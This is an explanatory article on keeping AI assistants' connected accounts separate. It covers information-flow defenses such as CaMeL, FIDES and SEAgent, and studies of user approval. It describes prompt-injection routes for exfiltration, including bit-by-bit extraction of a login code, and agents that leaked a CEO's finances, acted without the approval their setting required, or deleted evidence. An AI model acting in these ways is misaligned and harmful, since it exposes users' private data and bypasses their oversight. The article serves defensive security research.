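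Stolen data can also leave through a channel other than the read-only account. In Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, it left through web requests, and a second email account could serve the same purpose. Suppose a user gives an assistant read-only access to a work account and full access to a personal one. An invitation to the work calendar could make the assistant read a confidential work email and send its contents from the personal address. Both permissions would work as intended, and preventing the theft would require controlling the flow of information between the accounts.

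In the earlier count, adding a shared family calendar raised the number of routes from 8 to 27. With read-only access to that calendar, the number is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and with free/busy access alone it is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

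## Keeping accounts separate inside one assistant

In autumn 2026, Shane Mac, who runs the startup XMTP Labs, was using two AI agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot service. One, named "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that an employee warned Mac about a message in a team channel that showed his checking and savings balances, construction costs for a house, and his recurring payments for Netflix and car insurance.

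Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that Mac wanted a monthly financial summary sent only to him. It was posted in the company Slack instead, where other executives could read it for about two hours. The finance agent had no access to Slack, but it could talk to the agent that did. Nobody had attacked Mac, and neither agent had unusually broad access.

Reports differ on what went wrong. According to Mint, the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac said the agent had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. According to Heute, the title "CFO" made the executives' channel seem a sensible place to post. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, but Business Today's *xAI Launches Grok Bot* says each bot has its own. It also reports that the bots can message each other and share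 context, which would be enough to pass the balances from one bot to another. The Grok Bot team told Mac it had fixed the problem.

Mac lacked account separation, which can leave both accounts fully readable and limit only what passes between them. That limit cut the attack routes from 64 to 16 in the earlier count. Least privilege, which limits what an assistant can do inside each account, would not have helped much, since each agent had roughly the access its job called for.

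### Which flows are appropriate

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, fits Mac's case better than a simple division of information into secret and public. It holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Judging a flow means asking whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Mac's bank could properly send him his balances, and he could share them with an accountant in confidence, but their disclosure to his colleagues broke the norms.

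An account is a rough stand-in for a setting. A personal inbox may hold both a bank statement and the date of a school play, and a work calendar may include a lunch with the user's partner. A rule that blocks all information from crossing between accounts would stop the assistant from telling the partner about that lunch. It also wouldn't stop the assistant from forwarding one friend's medical news to another friend who writes to the same address. However, software can easily check account boundaries but can't yet reliably check norms for sharing information.

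### Labels, separate conversations and separate identities

The weakest form of separation is to label each search result "work" or "personal" and tell the model to keep the two apart. Mac had done something similar by naming his agents. "I thought I had things set up as separate," he told Mint. A label is only more text in the model's input, and the model may give it too little weight.

No published test seems to measure how well account labels work, but *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports results for another kind of reminder, a defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this short reminder lowered the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1%, and the model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks.

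A stronger design allows one account per conversation, as Gemini does. An attacker who plants an email in the personal inbox then can't use it to reach work data, because the model has no work tools and has read no work text. The main weakness is memory. If the assistant saves facts in one conversation and retrieves them in another, text can move between accounts even though no tool connects them. Palumbo and colleagues found this kind of channel in OpenClaw, where agents with different audiences shared a memory.

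Keeping accounts separate means the user has to ask the same question once per account and combine the answers by hand. A research system called IsolateGPT automates that work. It gives each tool its own isolated model and uses a central model to plan the task and pass information between them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that IsolateGPT cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to 0.8%. But on two-tool tasks from another benchmark, the share of correct tool calls fell from 79% to 37%, and the average time rose from 10 seconds to 34. The central model was also vulnerable when it retrieved documents containing planted instructions, and 43–55% of those attacks worked, depending on the type of harm.

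A third option is to give the agent its own account, with its own address and calendar. The agent has no credentials for the user's mailbox, so the user forwards individual emails or shares a particular calendar. An attacker who misleads the agent can reach only what the user has shared.

Anthropic's Claude Tag is the nearest commercial example. Fortune (2026) reports that it lets a whole company use a single Claude identity in Slack, where employees can see its work and correct it. Because the identity belongs to the company, it doesn't require access to any employee's personal mailbox. However, anyone who gains access to a channel can also steer the agent.

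An agent with its own account can still reveal information it has. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* describes an agent that reported a pothole to a local council from its own email address, but gave its user's real name without permission. And if a user shares both work and personal material with the agent's account, the two are no longer separate.

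### Tracking where data came from

The strongest designs attach limits to the data itself. Software outside the model records where each piece of data came from, tracks it as the assistant uses it, and checks that history before any potentially harmful action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, connects them to information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s.

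Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a study from Microsoft, describe two labels for each piece of data. One is the set of people allowed to read it, R, and the other is the set of people who may have written it, W. When the assistant combines x and y, the labels of the result are

R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

W(x, y) = W(x) ∪ W(y).

Suppose only the user and a colleague, Priya, are allowed to read a work email, and only the user and their partner, Sam, are allowed to read a family event. Only the user is allowed to read a summary that draws on both, because nobody else has access to both sources. The assistant can show the summary on the user's screen but can't send it to Priya or Sam. Combining the sources also increases the number of people who could have influenced the result, since anyone who wrote either one could have affected the summary.

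Before the assistant sends anything, the software checks that everyone who can read the destination is also allowed to read the data. This would have stopped the leak of Mac's balances however the agent had understood its instructions, because only Mac was allowed to read the balances and other executives could read the Slack channel. The label recording who may read the data would have to stay on it when one agent messaged the other, which is hard to arrange if each agent comes from a different company.

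### CaMeL: plan before reading

CaMeL, a system published in 2025, plans how to carry out a request such as "Email Sam the date of my next work trip" before the assistant has read any outside text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that CaMeL refines Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models.

1. A privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program that finds the right email, extracts the date and sends it to Sam.
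2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs the date, a quarantined model reads the email and returns a value. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the security policy before a sensitive call such as sending the email.

If the work email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the model that chooses the tools never reads it, so the instruction can't add a step to the program.

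Injected text can still change a value. In a test by Ji and colleagues, the owner of a simulated smart home asked CaMeL to let in the owner's daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to that message, and CaMeL gave the attacker access to the front door. A policy that refused any ID from a message would also keep the daughter out.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, and CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then email an outsider if "rich" is true, which reveals one bit of information about the balance. The software around the interpreter lets a program retry, so an attacker could repeat the process to extract the whole secret. Getting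 the privileged model to write such a program would probably be difficult, since it reads only the user's request.

In the same study, CaMeL completed half as many AgentDojo banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose tracking rules come with computer-checked proofs. Its checks are always on, yet it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

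### FIDES: hide the text until it is needed

Costa and colleagues built a more flexible system, FIDES, which decides each step as it goes. Suppose a user asks it to summarize their three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

1. The planning model calls the email tool. FIDES labels the subjects and bodies as untrusted, stores them in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.
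2. The planning model asks an isolated model with no tools to summarize those variables. FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
3. The planning model calls the Slack tool, giving the colleague's name and the name of the variable that holds the summary.
4. Software checks the labels. If the call is allowed, it replaces the variable's name with the summary and sends the message.

Planted text could make the summary false or empty, but couldn't change who receives the summary. FIDES hides a result from the planning model only when showing it would lower the conversation's trust level, so the model can still use trusted details.

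Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed in each of the four environments when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks after they removed cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
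| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack with or without FIDES. With the checks on, the agent using FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. Without checks, the ordinary agent averaged 84%.

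Some of the lost tasks would be hard for any such system to recover. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names, and a better model reduced these. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do better still.

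### Rules that the agent can't override

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues published SEAgent, a framework that uses mandatory access control, in which every program on a system must follow fixed rules and cannot exempt itself. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trustworthy or personal. As the agents work, SEAgent records each flow of information as an arrow in a graph. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden paths.

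One SEAgent rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unverified outside text to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Suppose a text message tells the assistant to have another agent uninstall Slack. The second agent has never seen the message, but SEAgent's graph links the message to the uninstall command, so the rule blocks the command. Another rule blocks sending email after an agent has read sensitive personal data, even if no one planted an instruction.

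SEAgent stopped all the AgentDojo attacks, which succeeded 39.1% of the time against an undefended agent. On API-Bank, a separate benchmark of ordinary tasks, 68% to 75% of its tool calls were correct, depending on how many tools a task needed, compared with 63% to 79% for the undefended agent. Accuracy was similar, but the security and accuracy results come from different tasks. Booking a meeting that someone proposed by email can follow the same path as an attack, from outside text to a change in the calendar, and the API-Bank scores don't measure how many such requests SEAgent's rules would block.

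SEAgent's labels also separate personal data from general data, but they don't separate one account from another. To keep accounts separate, a developer would have to label each account's tools and write a rule such as "no path from work email to a message from the personal address".

Palumbo and colleagues built a similar monitor, FORGE, that can base a decision on where each part of an action came from. It may allow an action after the agent has read untrusted text if the user requested the action and the recipient came from an acceptable source. In their main example, FORGE blocks an action that sends information outside, was influenced by untrusted text and depends on sensitive data.

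That rule works well against prompt injection, but it would probably not have protected Mac, because no untrusted text was involved. To prevent accidental leaks, a system needs to restrict who may read the data even when there's no sign of an attacker.

### A question that needs both accounts

Keeping accounts separate is meant to stop information from flowing between them, but a user who asks a question that involves two accounts wants information from one to be used with the other.

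Noninterference, the strict definition of secrecy in computer security, requires that what an observer sees stays the same whatever the secret data contains. Suppose an assistant uses a private work calendar to email a boiler engineer about when the user can be at home. The email would have to be the same whether or not the user was busy at 3 p.m. on Thursday, so the assistant couldn't take that hour into account. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, so they use a weaker guarantee that blocks direct copying of secret data but allows some information to leak through the agent's choices.

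A practical compromise is to let only busy times cross from the work account to the personal one, in a fixed format. Suppose the engineer needs an hour between 9:00 and 17:00 on Thursday. The user's work calendar is busy from 9:00 to 10:00, from 11:00 to 12:30 and from 14:00 to 16:00. Software on the work side divides the day into 16 half-hour slots, marks each as 1 for busy or 0 for free, and passes on nothing else:

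1100 1110 0011 1100

The personal calendar has a physiotherapy appointment from 10:00 to 11:00, which is 0011 0000 0000 0000. A slot is free only if it is 0 in both rows, so the combined row is

1111 1110 0011 1100.

The user is free from 12:30 to 14:00 and from 16:00 to 17:00. The assistant, working in the personal account, emails the engineer to offer 12:30 or 16:00. The engineer learns nothing about the meetings, and the assistant has read no text from the work account.

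The row holds 16 bits of information. An outsider could change some of them by sending an invitation, but even a 50-character instruction would take about 400 bits in ordinary text encoding. Sharing the row also fits the norms of most offices, where colleagues can already see when someone is busy.

The question needs to be set in advance, as well as the format of the answer. If the personal side could send the work mailbox any yes-or-no question, an attacker could plant an instruction in a personal email that makes it ask whether the first digit of a login code is above 4, then keep narrowing down the code. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities, which is enough to identify a six-digit code. A fixed request, such as one for Thursday's busy times, doesn't let the attacker choose what to ask.

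FIDES supports limited answers of this kind, such as yes or no or a choice from a fixed list, and its policy can treat them as safe enough to act on. Costa and colleagues left them out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. The case for them therefore has no test results behind it and rests on how little information a few bits can carry.

### When only words will do

Busy times aren't enough for a task that depends on what a message says. Suppose Sam writes to the user's personal address to ask why the user will miss Thursday's school concert. The reason is in a work email from a client, who has moved a meeting to Lisbon. The user asks the assistant to draft a reply explaining this.

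FIDES could address the reply to Sam and have its isolated model write the explanation, without showing the work email to the planning model. Instructions in the email then couldn't change the recipient. But Sam isn't among the people allowed to read the email, so the confidentiality check would block the reply. A reply in a fixed format could include "busy on Thursday evening", but Sam already knows that.

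Someone has to decide that Sam may know about Lisbon, and the user can make that exception. Ideally it would cover one sentence and not the whole email, since Sam can reasonably learn where the user will be but perhaps not what the client is paying. In Garby and colleagues' system, each exception is an explicit step that a reviewer can find later. They also proved that relaxing one kind of label leaves the other in force, so letting Sam read a sentence from the work email wouldn't also let that email direct the assistant's next action.

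### What separation costs

Palumbo and colleagues offer the fairest comparison of the defenses' drawbacks, because they ran several defenses on the same tasks with the same model, GPT-4o. All the versions below also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results. An attack doesn't count as successful if the monitor blocked every call the attacker wanted.

| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
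|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Only the tools the request seems to need | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with rules on each action's origin | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The FIDES policy did worse here than in Microsoft's own test, probably because Palumbo and colleagues applied it to the benchmark's ordinary agent, which doesn't hide untrusted text in variables. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging rules than FIDES as a whole. Rules about the origin of each action stopped as many attacks as a blanket ban on acting after reading untrusted text, and allowed nearly twice as many tasks. They still blocked a quarter of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

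The average run took 5.9 seconds with the repeated request alone, 7.7 with the origin rules and 10.2 with the FIDES policy. Checking the rules accounts for very little of the difference. In another test of FORGE, a typical check took less than a millisecond, and SEAgent's checks took three to six milliseconds. Most of the delay probably comes from the model trying something else after the monitor refuses a call.

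User effort is the least studied drawback. Ji and colleagues measured part of it with simulated users, who needed an average of 3.1 messages to plan a trip with SEAgent and 2.7 without it. The extra messages arose because SEAgent clears the agents' working text after each round, and the researchers had switched off its security rules for that test. Somebody also has to prepare the labels. For AgentDojo's 74 tools, a language model proposed them and people checked them. Separating accounts could take less work, because an assistant can label everything from an account as "work" or "personal" when the user connects it, and ask again only when something needs to move between the two.

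## Consent at connection and approval of actions

Most of these defenses depend at some point on a person saying yes or no. A user gives consent once, when connecting an account, and it covers whatever the assistant may read or do there from then on. Approval comes later, before a particular action such as sending an email, and covers only that action. (Google extended approvals to more risky operations after the 2025 calendar attacks.)

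To give informed consent to a calendar connection, the user needs to know which calendars it includes, what the assistant can change there, where the data goes and whether any of this could change. The consent screen covers the first two reasonably well because it lists the scopes, but it has much less information about where the data goes. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and judged that 189 of them very likely call a second AI service. For example, few people who connect Zoom will know that when Claude searches meeting recordings through the connector, Zoom may pass the query to any of twelve outside companies.

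To give informed approval to an email, a user needs to see the exact recipient, text and attachments, and some of the history behind it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the assistant to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break the original instruction.

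Both decisions affect other people, who have no say in them. When one parent connects an assistant to the family calendar, nobody asks the other parent or the grandmother whose hospital appointment is on it. Any colleague who receives an email can let an assistant read it without asking the sender.

Users may also underestimate how much a calendar reveals about others. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant could share with its tools. Participants withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time, but they made the appropriate choice about meeting details in 98.4% of cases and were much more comfortable sharing those details. A family calendar entry such as "Mia, dentist" contains both a child's name and meeting details.

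### Connectors that change after consent

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of the 2,517 already available, 931 (37%) changed, and existing connectors gained 1,686 tools. Dropbox went from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write data rose from three to ten, and by the end four tools carried a label for those that can delete or overwrite data. PromptArmor says such changes rarely come with a notification or a new request for consent.

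A developer can often add tools without asking users for consent again, because an app that was granted a broad scope at the start can use more of it later. For example, users who had accepted ChatGPT's early request for write access to Gmail wouldn't have needed to see Google's consent screen again when the write functions arrived. A new scope normally requires new consent, but PromptArmor counted only 86 new scopes in the period when connectors added 1,686 tools.

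A user's consent in May could therefore cover abilities in July that the user has never heard of. The clearest cases are 21 connectors that were read-only and then gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content. Some users may have connected them because they were read-only.

PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if the changes look frequent and dangerous. One change every nine minutes across 2,517 connectors averages fewer than three changes per connector in six weeks. Many of the changes were probably harmless, such as a reworded tool description, and the 21 connectors that gained write access are less than 1% of the total. But many users have several connectors. If each has a 37% chance of changing in six weeks, independently of the others, someone with five has a 90% chance that at least one will change in that time.

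Asking for consent after every change would produce so many requests that few people would read them. A better rule might be to ask again only when a connector gains a new kind of power, such as writing to an account it could previously only read. In PromptArmor's study, that rule would have required new consent for 21 connectors instead of 931.

### OpenAI's approval defaults

When Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined ChatGPT's chat mode in late May and early June 2026, it asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to turn this off. OpenAI began letting users choose when connected apps ask for permission that June. OpenAI describes three settings, though not every user sees all of them:

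- "Always ask" makes ChatGPT ask before it reads an app's information or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, but it still asks before making changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets it go ahead with actions it considers low-risk. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.

On 14 September, OpenAI announced that new connections to ChatGPT's Health feature would follow the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. ChatGPT can then use connected health data whenever it is relevant, but it still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI said that more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use this data without asking each time.

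That figure may reflect what people want. Someone who connects a sleep tracker and asks why they are tired presumably expects ChatGPT to look at the data. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues chose "always share" in 48.9% of decisions about health and fitness, compared with 33.8% across all subjects. Each made only 20 permission decisions and was warned that the assistant might collect unnecessary data, so fatigue probably played little part. The comparison with OpenAI's figure is loose because these participants judged imagined situations, while OpenAI's users had already decided to connect their health data.

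Users may also approve requests out of habit or fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A user who turns off prompts may only be trying to avoid interruptions.

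OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing when users changed the setting. If most changed it at the first prompt, they probably wanted ChatGPT to have standing access, but if most changed it after dozens of prompts, they were more likely tired of being asked. The new default makes later figures harder to interpret because they will include people who never made a choice. New users who would prefer to be asked, as up to 30% of earlier users apparently did, now have to find the setting themselves.

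Even a real preference about health data may not extend to other accounts. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants chose "always share" in 43.8% of decisions involving a work calendar but in only 27.7% of those involving work email.

A setting may also do less than its name suggests. Michael and Roesner set one of Claude's tools to "Needs approval", and Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. The only stricter setting blocked the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, and Anthropic may have changed this since, but a user who picks "Needs approval" reasonably expects to be asked every time.

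### Do people notice harmful requests?

Approval protects a user only if they refuse the harmful requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding tool. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment that used commands known to be dangerous. According to the website Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify asking users less often. Most people also find computer commands harder to judge than emails. The decline within a session is still strong evidence of fatigue, because it compares people doing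 the same kind of review.

It also supports an argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) that extra prompts can make a system less safe by using up attention the reviewer will need for a dangerous one. An assistant that asks before every calendar search may leave its user less likely to notice a strange email.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something closer to everyday use. In the study, 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Although no attacker was involved, 7 of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

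One group approved or refused every action, and approved 40.3% of the seven actions. A second group had a model that approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The model referred all seven, but participants approved 46.1% of them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

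People who chose "never" didn't see those requests, so the decisions that remained may have been more permissive. That can't explain the whole difference, because even counting the actions that rules allowed or blocked automatically, about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the third group, compared with 40% in the first. Yan also recruited some participants for the third group alone, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Perhaps people who had written rules felt the rules already protected them, but the study doesn't establish this.

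Some of these approvals were sensible. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32% in the first group and 61% in the third. People still approved a substantial share of actions they hadn't asked for, even when shown a plain description.

Better prompts can help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided them equally among four designs.

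| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

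In the auditor example, the last design quotes the user's instruction and explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Adding information clearly helps, but the benefit of reorganizing it is less certain, because the 95% interval for that effect runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about 4 points more.

The better prompts also take about twice as long. For 18 requests a day, the median times add up to about ten minutes, compared with five for short descriptions. Half the requests in this study were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A real user might see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one, and would probably miss harmful requests more often than these figures suggest.

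People are even less likely to notice a problem when nobody asks them to approve anything. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants complete tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a malicious email made an agent reply with private information and delete the evidence. Even when an alert interrupted them as the agent produced suspicious output, only 25.0% of participants noticed anything odd. The rate was 20.0% with a constant reminder and 8.6% with a single warning at the start. The paper gives two different sizes for the single-warning group, 101 and 183, so the exact differences between groups are uncertain.

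Approval requests can fail because they explain an action poorly or because the user has switched them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of those 105, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. Some incidents involved both.

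Some evidence suggests that experienced users shift from approving each action to interrupting the assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Someone watching an assistant reorganize a calendar can step in when it goes wrong, but this is little help if a task starts when an email arrives at night and nobody is watching.

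### Letting software decide

If people tire of approving requests, software could learn to answer for them. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a user would share a piece of data, based on the user's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it answered only if confident. Accuracy was 66.9% for new users with no history, but choices from one to four earlier requests improved it considerably.

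At 85.1% accuracy, an assistant that made 18 such decisions a day would get two or three wrong. Wrongly denying access only causes an extra prompt or a failed task, but wrongly allowing it shares data the user wanted to keep private. An assistant could reasonably use these predictions for low-risk data and ask the user about the rest.

A more basic problem is that the model learns people's mistakes along with their preferences. Only 3.0% of Wu and colleagues' participants never shared more than a task required. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model trained on a tired user's approvals would also learn to approve too much. Even a correct prediction of what the user would approve doesn't protect against prompt injection. If a user normally lets the assistant send email, the model is likely to approve one more message,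 even if an attacker planted the request.

Software can also judge whether the action itself looks safe. In Anthropic's test, its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic made this kind of review the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans in August 2026.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue against leaving a model to decide whether an action is safe. Text that misleads an assistant might also mislead the model that checks its actions, and a request often leaves out information the checker would need. They surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users for approval during tasks, and none relied on a language model alone to judge safety.

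This argument is weaker for obviously dangerous commands, where the classifier did far better than people in Anthropic's figures, but it remains convincing for personal decisions. A classifier can detect an attempt to delete a mailbox, but not whether a user wants their partner to hear about a client meeting in Lisbon. Software should block what is clearly dangerous, and users should decide what depends on their relationships and wishes.

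Narrower approvals can reduce the number of prompts while leaving the decision with the user. In many products, "Always allow" for an email tool covers every later message, whatever the recipient or attachment. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that lets the user limit an approval, for example to particular recipients and to files in one folder. ConLeash prompts the user again when the agent goes beyond that limit. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond the limit.

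The 16 participants in one study gave these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones in an ordinary design, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. The study was small and run by the system's own developers, but the result makes sense, because people may be more willing to stop the prompts when they know what they are permitting. For a calendar, a user might always allow new events without guests but still require approval for every invitation.

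### Work accounts and administrators

Employers make some of these decisions for their staff. In Google Workspace, an administrator can block an outside app or limit the Google services it can reach. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can stop employees from consenting to apps themselves and have them request a review instead. These controls apply to the work account, so they can stop a connection before the assistant receives any data.

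An employer that pays for ChatGPT gets further controls inside the product. Administrators can choose an approval setting for the whole workspace and different settings for individual apps. They can also limit apps to certain roles, and an employee who tries to connect one may see the message "Admin approval required". Administrators can't rely on approval requests alone, because OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* notes that some apps may be on by default.

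These workspace settings don't apply when an employee connects the work account to a personal ChatGPT account. Enterprise customers can have OpenAI block such connections, but they have to verify their email domain and contact support, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. A company without this option could block ChatGPT in Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, but that would probably also stop employees from using the company's own ChatGPT workspace with their work accounts.

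The employee often has a good reason to join the accounts. A parent who checks only the work calendar may agree to a meeting during a school concert. When OpenAI extended support for multiple accounts to all plans in September, it encouraged users to bring personal and work accounts into the same conversation.

An employee who connects both work and personal email to a personal assistant account is consenting to share information that belongs partly to others. The work mailbox contains clients' messages and colleagues' plans, some of which the employer may have promised to keep confidential. Connecting both mailboxes also exposes the work one to instructions planted in the employee's personal email. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on app data from Enterprise workspaces, but in a personal account, whether it does can depend on settings the employee controls. If the employee leaves,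 the employer can close the work account, but anything the assistant has already copied into a personal conversation may remain there.

When an employee connects a personal account to the employer's workspace, the employer sets the rules for an assistant that can read the employee's family calendar and private email. The employer may also be able to inspect the employee's conversations with the assistant. Most employees would be unwise to accept this for a better schedule.

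An employer could instead share only busy times with the personal calendar, which would prevent most double bookings. A complete ban may be less effective than it looks, because employees who find it too inconvenient can forward messages or copy appointments by hand, which the employer's app controls won't detect.

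## Removing outward actions: restricted modes and disabled functions

A vendor can remove the actions through which data could leave. If an assistant can't send email, add guests to an event or open a live web page, a planted instruction to do any of these will fail however convincing it is. The vendor can then rely less on approval prompts, which depend on people who get tired, and on the model's resistance to prompt injection, which sometimes fails.

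Removing outward actions lowers x in the earlier route count, the number of actions that send data out. Someone with two joined accounts has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes for theft. Removing three of the four outward actions leaves 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 routes, and removing the last one leaves none. Outsiders can still write to as many sources as before, and the assistant still reads what they write.

### Fixed blocks and filters

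A filter that estimates whether text is malicious will sometimes be wrong. A fixed block prevents a type of action every time, regardless of the text. Vendors call such blocks deterministic because rewording an attack doesn't change the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model follows 2% of planted instructions, a filter misses 10% of the instructions the model would follow, and the user approves 25% of the resulting requests. If these rates are independent, 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005 of attacks succeed, or 1 in 2,000. But wording that misleads the model may also get past the filter. If the filter misses half of the instructions the model would follow, the success rate rises to 1 in 400. Removing the tool for sending email reduces the success rate of attacks that need it to zero, however many are attempted.

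A block on sending disrupts daily use more than a filter does, because it stops every legitimate email, while a good filter might stop one in a thousand. A block also covers only the ways of sending data out that its developer thought of. For example, Anthropic's rule about which web addresses Claude could open worked as written, but it didn't stop Ayush Paul's attack, which used permitted links.

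### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that consists mostly of fixed restrictions. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organizations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

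OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these restrictions:

- ChatGPT can browse only cached web pages, so search results may be missing or out of date.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, don't work at all.
- ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web and may not show any in ordinary replies, though it can still generate images and read uploaded ones.
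- It can't download files to analyze, but users can upload files themselves.
- Users can't let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, access the network.

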